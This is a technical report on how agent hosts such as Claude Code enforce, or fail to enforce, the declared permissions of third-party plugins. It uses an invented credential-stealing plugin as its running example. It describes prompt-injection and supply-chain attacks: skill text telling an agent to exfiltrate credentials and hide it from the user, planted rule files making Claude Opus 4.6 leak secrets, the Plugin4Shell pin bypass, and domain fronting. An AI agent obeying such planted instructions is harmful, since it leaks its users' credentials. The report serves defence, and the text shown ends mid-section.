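# Runtime enforcement and recall of third-party agent plugins that exceed their declared permissions

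## What agent plugins are and where their authority comes from

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as opening files, running commands, searching the web or writing to an online account. A plugin is a third-party package that extends an agent with new instructions, tools or connections. The host is the application that loads the plugin and carries out or relays its actions. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and the editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code) are both hosts. People usually install plugins from a registry, a catalogue that many vendors call a marketplace or store.

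A plugin can often reach files, networks or accounts that its author never said it needed. When one tries to, the people who run the agent platform, or a company's fleet of agents, can rely on runtime enforcement, in which the host refuses the access as the plugin attempts it, or on a recall, which disables, removes or replaces installed copies. How much either can achieve depends on how the plugin got its authority.

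Early plugins for language models had little authority to misuse. ChatGPT Plugins, which OpenAI offered from 2023 until April 2024, ran entirely on their developers' servers, could perform only the operations listed in a typed manifest, and had to pass a review before publication. Few developers or users adopted them. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) compares them with two later formats, the Model Context Protocol (November 2024) and Agent Skills (October 2025), and finds that each was easier to write for than its predecessor and put fewer limits on what a plugin could reach. The number of published skills grew quickly. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh et al., 2026) cites a crawl that found 15,082 skills on one marketplace in December 2025, another that found 73,193 there a month later, and a count of 238,180 across several platforms by March 2026.

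### The forms of plugin and where each one runs

A skill is a folder of written instructions for the agent, often with scripts. Its one required file, SKILL.md, has a short header with a name and description, followed by instructions in ordinary prose. At startup, as Li and colleagues describe, the host adds the name and description of every installed skill to the system prompt, the standing instructions for a session. When a user's request seems to match a description, the agent loads the rest of SKILL.md into the model's context. If the instructions call for a script, the agent runs it through the shell as an ordinary program on whatever machine the agent is using, and only the script's output, not its source code, enters the context.

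An MCP server is a program that offers tools and data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol. A local server runs on the user's machine and typically serves one client, according to the protocol's documentation. A remote server typically serves many clients over HTTP.

A connector runs on its maker's servers and reaches the user's accounts through access tokens, which an online service issues so that a program can act for a user. A token's scopes determine which operations the service will accept from whoever holds it. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* advises against catch-all scopes, because a thief who steals such a token gains access to everything it covers. A maker can also change a connector without publishing a release. Red Hat (2026) makes this point about MCP servers that a plugin contacts by web address, whose responses can change without a commit or review.

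VS Code runs editor extensions in a process called the extension host, where "host" has a narrower meaning than it does in this report. Microsoft's *Extension Host* lists local, browser-based and remote versions of that process, so an extension's code may run on the user's computer, in a browser or in a container elsewhere.

Bundles combine several of these forms. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) reports that GitHub, AWS, Anysphere, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel published an open standard on August 6, 2026 for packing skills and MCP servers into one installable unit. According to Anthropic's *Plugins reference*, Claude Code's bundles can also include hooks, which run automatically at set events such as the start of a session, and monitors, which are shell commands that keep running in the background. An MCP server inside a bundle starts automatically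 once the user enables the plugin.

### How a plugin inherits the host's reach

On a personal computer, the operating system controls what a program can access based largely on the user account it runs under. A host normally starts a script or a local MCP server under the user's own account. The new process can then open the user's files, read the environment variables where developers often keep passwords and keys, and use the network, without anyone granting the plugin each permission separately.

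Anthropic's *Discover and install prebuilt plugins through marketplaces* warns that plugins can "execute arbitrary code on your machine with your user privileges". In VS Code, the extension host has the same permissions as the editor, according to Microsoft's *Extension runtime security*. Red Hat notes that in Claude Code, a user who agrees only to an install can end up with a skill that invokes a command, which calls a script, which contacts an MCP server.

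Plugins usually inherit authority this way, but a host can prevent it. Li and colleagues note that the same SKILL.md runs inside a sandbox (an environment that confines what a program can reach) on Anthropic's Claude API but with full local privileges under Claude Code. Claude Code has since added modes that isolate files and network access, but users must turn them on, and its plugin monitors run outside any sandbox. The Model Context Protocol guidance recommends, but does not require, that clients start local servers with minimal privileges and let the user add more.

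A skill can use the host's access without containing any code, because the agent already has tools and the skill can direct it to use them. In an example from Red Hat, a harmless skill asks the agent to read a project's configuration file and report missing entries. An altered version adds a few sentences telling the agent to first read the user's cloud credentials, encode them into a web address, contact that address, and not tell the user. The agent does the reading and sending with its own file and network tools, so a code scanner has no program to examine.

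According to Pandey and colleagues, installing a skill lets it direct the agent but adds no privilege that the session lacked. If the skill directs the agent against the user, the agent becomes what security researchers call a confused deputy, a program that someone else has induced to misuse its legitimate authority. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) separates a context plane, where a skill shapes the model's reasoning, from an action plane, where files open and data leaves. A host that checks only tool calls can intervene only on the action plane, after the skill's text has already influenced the model's reasoning.

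Even a well-meant plugin can pass on someone else's instructions. Red Hat describes a finding by the security firm Pluto Security that Hookify, a plugin in Anthropic's official marketplace, fed rule files from the project folder into a channel the model trusted. The researchers planted five files disguised as ordinary project conventions, and all five led Claude Opus 4.6 to leak environment variables and local secrets. Anthropic closed the report as working as designed, reasoning that the user had already chosen to trust the folder. That position is defensible for a host, but it means that a user who trusts a folder also trusts every instruction in it.

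### Declared, granted and used permissions

The rest of this report uses as its example an invented plugin, invoice-reader, with 40,000 installations. Its declaration, the machine-readable list of resources and actions its developer says it needs, lists only read access to one invoices folder and network access to api.ledger.example. Release 2.3 does the advertised work, but it also reads the user's SSH keys, which are files used to log in to other computers, and sends them to a different server.

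Those two entries are the declared set. The granted set is whatever the host, the user or an administrator has allowed. On an ordinary local installation without a sandbox, that is nearly everything the user can reach. The used set is what the plugin accesses when it runs. For release 2.3, that is the two declared items plus the SSH keys and the other server.

Li and colleagues use the term "consent gap" for the difference between what a user approves and what the plugin receives. The user approves a skill based on its description and whatever else they read at installation. The skill can then take any action the agent can, in every later session, without asking again. The approval is also tied to the skill's identity, so it still applies after the skill's contents change. If invoice-reader is a skill on such a host, the consent users gave to an earlier release that did only what it declared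 also covers release 2.3.

A declaration does not close this gap by itself. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) warns against confusing what a skill says it needs with what it is authorised to use. It leaves the decision to the host's policy, which may use the declaration as one input. Many skills have no declaration. Of the 6,061 skills whose headers Pandey and colleagues could parse, only 770 had one, and 457 of those understated what the skill's files could do.

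A host can block only actions that fall outside a plugin's grant, while an investigator looking for overreach compares what the plugin did with what it declared. If the grant covers everything the user's account can do, release 2.3's theft of SSH keys is undeclared but permitted, and the host cannot block it until someone narrows the grant.

### A formal test and three cases

Ge (2026), in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, states the comparison between use and declaration as a condition on sets. Let P_decl be the permissions that plugin p declares, B(p) the operations it performs at runtime, and π(o) the permissions that an operation o requires. The plugin exceeds its declaration when

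⋃ { π(o) : o ∈ B(p) } ⊈ P_decl

Under the subset condition, a plugin exceeds its declared permissions if any of its operations requires a permission missing from the declaration. Ge uses this condition to define a malicious plugin, and adds that such a plugin also does its legitimate job, so the host cannot tell it from a benign one. The condition alone does not depend on motive, so a plugin also fails it if its publisher forgot to list a crash-reporting server.

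Release 2.3 needs access to a folder outside its declaration to read the keys, and it must connect to an undeclared server to send them. Either operation alone counts as undeclared access, no matter how many legitimate invoice reads the plugin also performs.

Checking a plugin against its declaration fails when the declaration is far wider than the task needs. If the publisher had asked for read access to the whole home folder and network access to any address, release 2.3 would steal the same keys and still pass. Detecting this problem, which *SkillScope* (2026) calls "task-conditioned over-privilege", requires comparing the declaration with what the task needs, and the result can change with each request. Agents cannot yet judge those needs reliably. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites a benchmark in which coding agents often left out necessary permissions and included unnecessary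 ones.

Over-wide declarations may well become more common once platforms start to enforce them, because publishers whose plugins are refused undeclared permissions have a reason to ask for more. Earlier studies of Android apps, browser extensions and Alexa voice skills found that developers asked for more permissions than they needed, while agent skills more often declare too few. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference to enforcement, since an Android app could not use a permission it had not requested, whereas the field where a skill declares its permissions does not restrict what it can do.

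A subset test also fails to detect harm done wholly within declared permissions. Suppose a user asks invoice-reader to total one invoice, and it uploads the entire folder to an account that its publisher controls at api.ledger.example. Every operation matches the declaration. The transfer is wrong because of its purpose and quantity, which a subset test does not check. An operator may still have good grounds to recall the plugin, but will have to justify the recall with evidence of harm.

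Applying the test to a real plugin raises problems of observation as well:

- **Coverage.** An observer sees only the operations that happen during the period of watching. Pandey and colleagues found evidence of shell capability in half of 6,309 skills but recorded shell use in about one in twelve during sandbox runs. A failed test therefore proves overreach, while a pass speaks only for the operations observed.
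- **Attribution.** When a skill acts through the agent's tools, someone must decide which operations belong to the skill. In the smaller group of skills for which the same researchers ran controls, shell use appeared in the control for every one.
- **Location.** A connector's operations take place on its maker's servers, where the host sees requests and replies but not what the maker does with the data in between.

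### From publisher to running session

Release 2.3 must get from its publisher to a session before it can read any keys, and different people can stop it along the way.

| Stage | What happens to release 2.3 | Who can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | The author, or an intruder using the author's account, publishes it | Fellow maintainers who review changes |
| Registry | The catalogue offers it for installation | The registry's operator, by reviewing or delisting it |
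| Installation | The host copies it onto a machine or enables it for an account | The user, the administrator and the maker of the host |
| Running session | The host loads it and the agent begins to act | The host, the user at an approval prompt, the administrator through policy; for a connector, also its maker and the service that issued the token |

A registry operator's most obvious power is delisting, which means removing a plugin from the registry so that nobody can find or newly install it there. Almost anyone can be an operator. Claude Code, for example, lets users add a marketplace from any git repository or local folder. Review also varies. Anthropic checks connectors against listing criteria before adding them to its directory, while the major community marketplaces for skills require no security review, according to Li and colleagues. Some plugins bypass the registry altogether.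 Claude Code loads plugins it finds in the user's skills folder, without a marketplace or an install step.

At installation, the details pane in Anthropic's Claude Code can list the commands, hooks and servers that a plugin will add. For a plugin from a local or custom marketplace, it may show only that Claude Code will discover the components during installation. Administrators can restrict which marketplaces their users add. However, a repository's own list of MCP servers is not a full inventory; Anthropic notes that plugins and connectors can add others.

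Updates follow the same path, as would a repaired release 2.4. By default, Claude Code automatically updates plugins from most of Anthropic's official marketplaces but not from third-party ones. A running session keeps the version it loaded until someone reloads the plugins or starts a new session. Li and colleagues observe that after a skill is delisted, copies persist in other repositories and on the machines of people who installed it.

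## Writing a declaration that software can enforce

A host can apply Ge's test at runtime only if software can decide, for every attempted operation, whether an entry in the declaration covers it. A person would have to interpret an entry such as "needs your invoices" to make that decision. An enforceable entry specifies the actor, the action, the resource, the limits, and the exact version of the plugin.

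### The parts of an entry

A declaration for invoice-reader could look like this. The format is invented, and no current host reads it.

```json
{
  "plugin": "invoice-reader",
  "version": "2.3",
  "sha256": "(digest of the release archive)",
  "allow": [
    {
      "who": "scripts/read-invoices",
      "action": "file.read",
      "resource": "{invoices_folder}/**",
      "limits": { "max_file_mb": 10 }
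    },
    {
      "who": "scripts/read-invoices",
      "action": "https.post",
      "resource": "api.ledger.example:443",
      "limits": { "max_upload_mb_per_day": 20 }
    }
  ],
  "otherwise": "deny"
}
```

Each entry names the component that receives the permission, since a bundle may hold a skill, a script, an MCP server and a background monitor. Both entries name one script, so the other components get no permissions. Attributing actions to a skill is still a problem when the agent itself acts on the skill's instructions.

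**Action.** Reading a file is different from changing or deleting it. A word like "access" covers all three.

**Resource.** The user picks the invoices folder at installation, and the host fills in its path. The host must check which file each operation actually reaches, because a link inside the folder can point to the SSH keys. A permitted server can also redirect a request elsewhere, so the host must check each new address. According to Anthropic's *Create and distribute a plugin marketplace*, Claude Code holds every redirect to the same rules as the first address when it downloads plugin archives.

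A daily cap on uploads would slow a publisher that copies the whole folder to its own account at the permitted address. It would not stop a publisher willing to spread the copying over many days, because the cap limits only how much is uploaded each day, whatever the purpose.

**Version.** The digest is a short value computed from the archive's contents, and any change to the archive changes it. An archive cannot contain its own digest, so the registry has to keep this record beside the release.

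Suppose component c attempts action a on resource r, in quantity x, while running code with digest h. The host permits the operation only if the declaration has an entry (C, A, R, L) such that

c ∈ C, a ∈ A, r ∈ R, x ∈ L, and h = the digest of the reviewed release.

If the publisher replaces the second entry with "network access", A becomes every network action and R becomes every address, so any connection meets those two conditions.

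| What release 2.3 attempts | Both entries exact | Exact file entry, "network access" | "File access" and "network access" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Contact api.ledger.example | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Read the SSH keys | Refused | Refused | Allowed |
| Contact the other server | Refused | Allowed | Allowed |

In the middle case the file entry still protects the keys, but the plugin can send the invoices to the other server. It can also send any password in its environment variables, which it can read without file access. If both entries are vague, the plugin can carry out the whole theft.

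Exact entries create some work for the publisher. If it moves the service to a new address or adds a crash reporter, it has to change the declaration and ask for approval again.

### What current platforms do with a declaration

A Claude Code plugin's manifest, plugin.json, has no field for permissions. The schema in Anthropic's reference includes the plugin's name, version, components and dependencies. The manifest is optional, and the only field it must contain is the name. If the publisher of invoice-reader added a top-level "permissions" field, Claude Code would ignore it and load the plugin as usual.

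Anthropic has the host ignore unknown manifest fields so that one manifest can serve several tools. The validator that publishers can run before release only warns about unknown fields unless they choose strict mode. However, Anthropic lists an unknown key inside a monitor's configuration as an error. Ignoring unknown fields makes sense for descriptive data but is dangerous for a permissions list, because a reviewer may read the list and assume that the host applies it.

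Another manifest field lets a publisher have Claude Code ask the user to choose a directory when enabling the plugin. Claude Code passes the chosen path to the plugin as a setting. The setting does not stop the plugin from reading files elsewhere, although the field looks like a limit.

Bundled subagents, which are helper agents with their own instructions, do have some real limits. A subagent's file can deny it specific tools, such as those for writing and editing. Claude Code also does not let a plugin's subagents bring their own hooks, MCP servers or permission mode. These controls apply to whole tools and settings, so they cannot confine a subagent to the invoices folder.

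#### Fields in a skill's header

In Claude Code, a skill's `allowed-tools` field lists the tools that the agent may use without asking. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* explains that this approval lasts for the turn that invokes the skill and ends when the user sends another message. Every other tool stays available under the session's ordinary permission settings, although the field's name suggests a complete list of what the skill may use.

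If invoice-reader's header lists only the Read tool, the agent can still run shell commands if those settings allow it. The header restricts nothing, and it may remove a prompt where the user would have noticed a strange file path. Anthropic warns that "a skill can grant itself broad tool access". A skill stored in a project can do this even when someone runs Claude Code non-interactively in a folder they have never marked as trusted.

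An author can narrow the approval to a command pattern, for example one bundled script with any arguments. This makes the approval safer, but it still doesn't block commands outside the pattern.

Claude Code has a separate field, `disallowed-tools`, that does remove tools while a skill is active, but it has two weaknesses as a security control. The skill's author writes it, so a malicious author can leave it out. The restriction also ends when the user sends their next message, while the skill's instructions stay in the model's context, so the agent may still follow them on later turns with the removed tools available again.

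The pre-approval field, `allowed-tools`, is also more portable than the restriction field, `disallowed-tools`. The Agent Skills standard has six header fields: `name`, `description`, `license`, `compatibility`, `metadata` and `allowed-tools`. Anthropic's upload service for claude.ai rejects a skill with any other field, including `disallowed-tools`. A publisher could put a permissions list inside `metadata` or describe the skill's requirements in up to 500 characters in `compatibility`, but Claude Code accepts both without acting on them.

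The `paths` field could also mislead a reviewer. Its file patterns control when Claude loads the skill automatically, but they don't restrict which files the agent opens afterwards. If an author enters the invoices folder, the skill might appear to be limited to that folder.

Claude Code also ignores a misspelled header field without reporting an error, and if the header does not parse, it loads the skill with no fields set. A typo in `disallowed-tools` therefore removes the restriction, but the skill still runs. A host that enforced declarations would need to refuse to load a skill whose declaration it could not read.

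From version 2.1.282, administrators can partly remedy this with a managed setting that makes Claude Code ignore `allowed-tools` in personal and project skills. The organisation's own rules and the normal prompts then apply.

#### Tool annotations and OpenClaw metadata

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server can attach annotations to each tool it offers. In the protocol's November 2025 revision, these include hints about whether a tool only reads data, whether it may destroy data, whether repeating a call has further effects, and whether it reaches outside systems. The specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A client may therefore use them to decide how to present a trusted server's tools, but not as evidence of what an unknown server's tools do.

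Even an accurate hint may be too coarse. A tool that copies SSH keys changes nothing on the user's machine, so its publisher could label it read-only with some justification. The hints can't specify a folder or a server address.

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent. In its documentation from early 2026, a skill's metadata can list programs, environment variables and configuration settings that the skill requires. When OpenClaw loads skills, it leaves out any whose requirements are missing. If invoice-reader lists one environment variable, OpenClaw checks that the variable exists, but listing it does not stop the skill from reading others. OpenClaw's plugins use a separate format. OpenClaw's *Plugin Manifest* requires a schema for a plugin's configuration, which lets the host reject malformed settings but does not limit what the plugin's code can access.

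| Declaration | What the publisher can state | What the host does | Effect on access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code plugin manifest | Identity, components, dependencies | Loads the components and ignores unknown top-level fields | Informs only |
| `allowed-tools` in a skill | Tools or command patterns | Skips approval prompts for one turn | Widens access |
| `disallowed-tools` in a Claude Code skill | Tools to withhold | Removes them until the user's next message | Enforced, briefly |
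| MCP tool annotations | Hints about a tool's behaviour | May adjust its handling if it trusts the server | Informs only |
| OpenClaw skill metadata | Programs, variables and settings required | Leaves out the skill if any are missing | Enforced as a precondition, not a limit |

None of these formats can express invoice-reader's two entries as limits. An operator has to restate the entries in the host's permission rules, a sandbox or a network filter, or use a research system. Two examples are AgentBound, which generates manifests for MCP servers, and SkillGuard, which gives each skill a permission list.

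Common packaging does not solve the problem either, because hosts that read the same package must still agree on what a permission in it means, and each must enforce it. This applies to Agent Plugins 1.0, which GitHub presents as an end to maintaining a separate manifest and folder layout for each agent.

### Tying the declaration to the reviewed code

A reviewer who approves invoice-reader has approved particular files. The host needs a way to recognise those files later, and it can use a version string, a commit or a file digest.

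The publisher chooses a plugin's version string, and Claude Code uses it to decide whether an update is available. If the publisher changes the code but leaves the version at 2.3, existing users keep their old copy and Claude Code reports that the plugin is up to date. Red Hat notes that reinstalling the plugin fetches whatever is on the default branch at that moment. Two machines can therefore both report version 2.3 while running different code, so an approval recorded as "invoice-reader 2.3" does not identify which code the reviewer approved.

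A commit is a saved state of a git repository, identified by a 40-character value that git computes from the commit's contents and history. A marketplace entry can pin a plugin to one commit. If the entry also names a branch or tag, the commit takes precedence. If there is neither a version string nor a pin, Claude Code uses the newest commit as the version, so every change to the source becomes an update.

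For a plugin in a zip archive, the marketplace entry can include the archive's SHA-256 digest. Claude Code checks each download against this digest and installs the file only if it matches. The check confirms that the archive is the one the entry describes, but not that its code is safe.

If neither the manifest nor the marketplace entry sets a version, Claude Code uses the first 12 characters of the digest as the version label. Fleet operators should record all 64 characters. Twelve hexadecimal characters hold only 48 bits, so a publisher who prepares many variants of a harmless archive and a harmful one could expect to find one of each with the same label after tens of millions of attempts.

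Red Hat's August 2026 article describes plugin updates as having no version pinning or content hash, while Anthropic documents both. The two accounts are consistent if Red Hat is describing an entry with no pin, since pins are optional and users depend on the marketplace's maintainer to add them.

Even a correct pin leaves some code uncovered:

- **The catalogue.** Claude Code can follow a branch or tag of a git-hosted marketplace but cannot pin the marketplace itself to a commit. Whoever controls the catalogue can move every pin in it.
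- **Code that arrives later.** One example in Anthropic's reference starts an MCP server with npx, a tool that can download a package from the npm registry and run it. The example names no package version. Another uses a startup hook to install packages into a folder that survives plugin updates.
- **Loose skills.** Claude Code watches personal and project skill folders and picks up edits during the session. Anyone who can write to the folder can change an approved skill without a new release.

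An operator can partly close this gap by requiring plugins to include their dependencies in the archive or to pin them too. However, pinning can hinder a recall, because an installation pinned to a bad version may keep that version.

### Plugin4Shell

A pin also works only if the host checks what it installed. In *Plugin4Shell*, disclosed on September 17, 2026, the security company AIR reports that the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI requested the pinned commit but never verified that they had received it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could make the agent install different code while the plugin still appeared to be pinned.

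The attacker needed control of the repository but not of the marketplace. The attacker could be the original author, a new owner, or someone who had stolen a maintainer's account. AIR says its earlier research involved 925 hijacked skills whose repositories had changed hands and which 134,000 agents were already using. The industry adopted pinning in response to that kind of substitution.

AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because an agent could install the replacement without any action by the user. An organisation could review a plugin, pin it to the reviewed commit and still receive different code. Marketplace operators could reduce the exposure by accepting only certain code-hosting services, but this did not help with Gemini CLI. Only the makers of the agents could fully fix the problem. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes a one-line fix in which the agent checks which commit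 is in place after fetching the code and stops if it differs from the pin.

Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179, and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' public pages on September 27 and found no sign of a fix for Copilot. GitHub's reference still described pinned installations as unaffected by later changes in a branch. Google told AIR on August 4 that it would not patch Gemini CLI, which it was retiring for most users.

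AIR had a commercial interest in the story, because it sells a plugin marketplace and a filtering product and says customers using them were unaffected. OpenAI's changelog supports the finding for Codex, with an entry about verifying plugin checkouts. The evidence for Claude Code is weaker. Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR, but Digital Matters points out that the June 16 release notes do not mention it. Digital Matters also found no vendor advisory or CVE, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability.

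Anthropic's release notes gave administrators no reason to treat 2.1.179 as urgent, so fleet operators should require at least the fixed version of each host before they rely on commit pins. They should also reinstall or independently check plugins that an older version fetched, because a check on new installations does not verify copies already on disk.

### When an update asks for more

A new release should not automatically inherit an old approval. The host can compare the new declaration with the approved one. If the new declaration permits only operations that the approved one already permitted, the update can proceed without further approval. Otherwise, someone should approve the additions first.

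The comparison must cover what the entries permit, not just their wording. Changing `api.ledger.example` to `*.ledger.example` adds no line to the declaration but may let the plugin reach many more servers. Raising the upload cap from 20 to 200 megabytes also widens access, as does giving a background monitor an entry that only a script had before. A list of free-text permissions does not support this comparison.

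While an update's request for new permissions is pending, the host can keep the old release, which is simple but delays any security fix in the new one. Alternatively, the host can install the new code and keep the old grant, so that the fix takes effect and the new feature fails until someone approves the request. This works only if the host enforces the grant and the plugin can handle a denied permission. When an update to a Google Chrome extension needs permissions that trigger a new warning, Chrome disables the whole extension until the user accepts them.

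Claude Code has no general permissions list to compare. A user's decision to enable a plugin persists through updates and reinstallations. If a skill adds a tool to `allowed-tools`, the tool can be pre-approved the next time someone invokes the skill.

Claude Code does ask again in one case. A marketplace entry can include a command that produces login details for downloading a private archive. Anthropic explains that Claude Code shows the user this command and the archive's address each time the plugin is installed or updated, and runs the command only if the user accepts. If the command or the address changes in between, Claude Code refuses to continue, though it ignores changes to the address's query string. A background update does not run the command and leaves the installed version in place. The same procedure would suit a change in permissions.

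Comparing declarations between releases would not catch invoice-reader. Release 2.3 has the same two entries as the release before it, so there is nothing new to approve. The host detects the change in behavior only when the plugin tries to open the SSH keys.

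## Blocking access outside the declaration

Software can stop release 2.3 from opening the SSH keys only at an enforcement point, a place in the system where it can detect an attempted access and refuse it. Agent platforms have four: a gateway that checks tool calls, an operating-system sandbox or container, a proxy on outbound network traffic, and the remote service that decides what an access token permits. Each receives different information about what a plugin does, so an operator who relies on only one leaves some accesses unchecked.

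### What each enforcement point can check

A gateway between the agent and its tools receives each call's tool name and arguments, and can refuse the call before the tool starts. Claude Code's permission rules do a similar job inside the host by matching the text of a shell command or the path in a file request. Neither check covers what a program does once it is running. When the agent runs invoice-reader's script, the call contains one shell command, and the script then opens files and connections without making further tool calls. A local MCP server can also open files and connections, even if the agent never calls it.

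An operating-system sandbox limits the running process and every process it starts, so the limits hold even if a command does more than its name suggests. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's optional sandbox covers only shell commands and does not run on native Windows. Turning it on does not protect the SSH keys, because a sandboxed command can write to only a few folders but can read almost the whole computer. The sandbox has no built-in list of credential files to block, so an operator has to block the folder that holds the keys.

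Local MCP servers and hooks run outside this sandbox, with the user's full access. The agent's own file tools follow permission rules rather than sandbox settings, so a setting that hides the keys from shell commands does not stop the Read tool. A permission rule that denies Read for the folder blocks both shell commands and the Read tool, because Claude Code merges such rules into the sandbox's configuration. An operator can also run all of Claude Code, including its plugins, in a container or virtual machine, but each plugin can then reach whatever Claude Code needs for its own work.

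By default, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed if a required software package is missing, and lets the agent retry blocked commands outside the sandbox. Administrators can switch off both behaviours. A sandboxed program also shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the rest of the machine, and Anthropic notes that a kernel vulnerability could in theory let the program escape.

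An outbound proxy relays network connections and checks their destinations. Sandboxed commands in Claude Code can reach the network only through such a proxy, and the list of permitted domains starts empty. With manual approvals, Claude Code prompts the user the first time a command needs a new domain, though an administrator can have it block unlisted domains instead. Docker Sandboxes, which run an agent inside a small virtual machine, work similarly. According to Docker's *Local policy*, web traffic leaves through a proxy on the user's computer, and other TCP connections need a rule for their address and port.

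Such a proxy usually checks only the hostname that the program supplies, because encryption hides the rest of the request. In domain fronting, a program gives the proxy a permitted hostname but puts a different one inside the encrypted request. A service that hosts both sites then delivers the request to the second one. Docker and the hosting company Vercel document this limit of domain lists. Broad entries can be abused even without domain fronting, since a rule that permits github.com also lets a plugin upload files to a stranger's account there.

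The remote service checks the scope of the access token in each request. This is the only one of the four checks that still applies when a connector runs on its maker's servers. However, the service cannot determine which plugin caused a request or whether the user wanted it. The scope may also be wider than anyone intended. Docker's *MCP gateway* describes a sequence of fallbacks for choosing scopes. If none supplies any, the gateway software omits the scope from its request and the service applies its default grant, so operators should state the scopes themselves.

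Keeping the token away from the plugin is safer still. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a design in which git runs in a sandbox with only a limited credential. A proxy outside the sandbox checks each request, for example to confirm that it pushes only to the configured branch, and then attaches the real token. Claude Code can also mask a credential, so that sandboxed commands receive a placeholder that is useless if stolen, and the proxy substitutes the real value on requests to chosen hosts. Masking does not work for SSH keys, because an SSH login never transmits the private key and the proxy has nothing to replace. Operators have to block reads of SSH keys instead.

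### Tracing the theft by invoice-reader

Suppose the agent runs the script from release 2.3 in Claude Code. The administrator has turned on the sandbox, denied reads of the SSH folder and allowed network access only to api.ledger.example. The last column shows a harder variant, in which the publisher sends the stolen key to its own account at the declared host.

| Enforcement point | Reading the SSH keys | Contacting the other server | Sending a key through api.ledger.example |
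|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Misses it, because the call names only the script | Misses it for the same reason | Misses it for the same reason |
| Sandbox | Refuses | Blocks any route except the proxy | Permits the connection, but the script has no key to send |
| Outbound proxy | Not involved | Refuses | Permits, because the host is on the list |
| Token scope | Not involved | No effect, because the publisher runs that server | Permits, if the token allows uploads |

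Network rules alone would stop the original theft, since the publisher has little use for a key that cannot leave the machine, but they do not stop the variant. A private key takes up a few kilobytes, so the 20-megabyte daily cap in the declaration does not keep it from being sent. A proxy that decrypts traffic could search for text that looks like a key, but the publisher can scramble the key before sending it. Only the rule against reading the file stops both versions, so an operator with little time should write that rule first.

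The result also depends on the plugin's form. If invoice-reader were a local MCP server started by Claude Code, neither the sandbox nor its proxy would apply, and both versions would succeed.

### When a skill's text steers the agent

Release 2.3 could instead omit the script and include an instruction in SKILL.md for the agent to read the keys. This theft is easier to detect in one respect, because the agent has to call its Read tool and the call includes the path of the key. But the call is hard to attribute to the skill, because it records only the agent as the actor. It looks the same as a call the agent would make if the user had asked for help with a faulty SSH setup.

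A host can still forbid the agent from reading the keys, but the rule then applies to the user's own requests and to every other plugin. To enforce only invoice-reader's declaration, the host would need to trace the call to invoice-reader. According to *SkillScope*, a skill's actions may come from its text, its scripts or the interaction of the two.

Better records help somewhat. *Harnessing Agent Skills* distinguishes an inventory, which lists the skills available to an agent, from provenance, which records the skills, versions and permission decisions involved in a particular run. But if three skills were in the model's context when it read the keys, recording their presence does not show which one prompted the read.

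Some researchers check whether the user's request justifies the action, whichever skill prompted it. *AGATE* (2026) describes an earlier system, AuthGraph, that works out what a request authorises from the user's prompt and the list of tools, with no outside text in its context. AuthGraph then compares the result with what the agent does. *AGATE* also records where data came from and counts effects so that an agent cannot use one authorisation repeatedly.

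*RuntimeTickets* (2026) checks outgoing data. Before a run, the host fixes who may receive the result, how much the agent may send, and a test that the data must pass. A proxy on every outbound connection enforces these terms, and a malicious skill author cannot change them. This could catch the harder variant of the theft if the test can distinguish an invoice from a disguised key. *RuntimeTickets* also sets a sensible standard for any defence, which must prevent the harm from a malicious skill and still let a benign twin of that skill do its job.

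### AgentBound

MCP servers are easier to confine than skills because each one runs as a separate program. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) presents a manifest for these servers and an engine that enforces it.

The manifest is a JSON file with a short description of the server and a list of capabilities from a fixed vocabulary of 18. To build the vocabulary, the researchers collected 16 uses of agents from the literature, matched them to Android permissions and adapted the result to desktop computers. The capabilities are broad. The manifest for invoice-reader would list `mcp.ac.filesystem.read` and `mcp.ac.network.client`, which don't specify a folder or an address. The user approves a particular folder and web address when the server first runs. If the agent requests a kind of access that isn't in the manifest, the engine aborts the run. Developers can also put fixed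 details in the manifest, such as the one address a server always contacts.

The engine, AgentBox, runs each server in its own Docker container, which isolates the server's processes from the rest of the machine. The container starts with no privileges. AgentBox then attaches the approved folders, passes in the approved environment variables and sets firewall rules for the approved hosts, without changing the server's code. If invoice-reader ran this way with only the invoices folder attached, its container would not contain the user's SSH keys.

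AgentBox's network rules have two weaknesses. First, AgentBox downloads and installs the server's package before it applies the firewall. Package managers such as npm can run a package's own code during installation, so a malicious package may be able to send data out before the rules take effect. Second, AgentBox converts each permitted hostname into IP addresses and permits those. Unrelated websites often share an address, so the server may be able to reach sites that were not permitted.

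#### How accurate the generated manifests were

Few developers will write manifests for a system that nobody yet requires, so Bühler and colleagues had language models write them. They took the 300 MCP servers with the most GitHub stars in one directory and could use 296 of them. GPT-5-mini drafted five manifests for each server, and GPT-5 merged them. The work, including a comparison with Android's permission list, cost $99.25. About 83% of the manifests included outgoing network access, 80% reading environment variables and 74% reading files. Many popular servers need the same broad kinds of access that someone stealing data would want, so the protection depends on which folders and addresses users approve.

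The headline accuracy of 80.9% is based on a small sample. The researchers sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers, and 74% did not reply. Seventeen developers accepted the manifest, four rejected it and four were still discussing it. The figure matches 17 acceptances out of 21 decisions.

To check the quality of the generated manifests, two of the researchers wrote manifests for 48 servers by hand. The generated versions agreed with 787 of the 816 manual decisions about individual capabilities, or 96.5%. This percentage overstates their quality, because most servers need only a few capabilities and a correct "no" counts as much as a correct "yes". The generated manifest matched the manual one completely for 28 of the 48 servers. Of the 29 errors, 23 were omissions, which would break a legitimate function under default refusal, and six were capabilities the server did not need.

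#### What it blocked and what it cost

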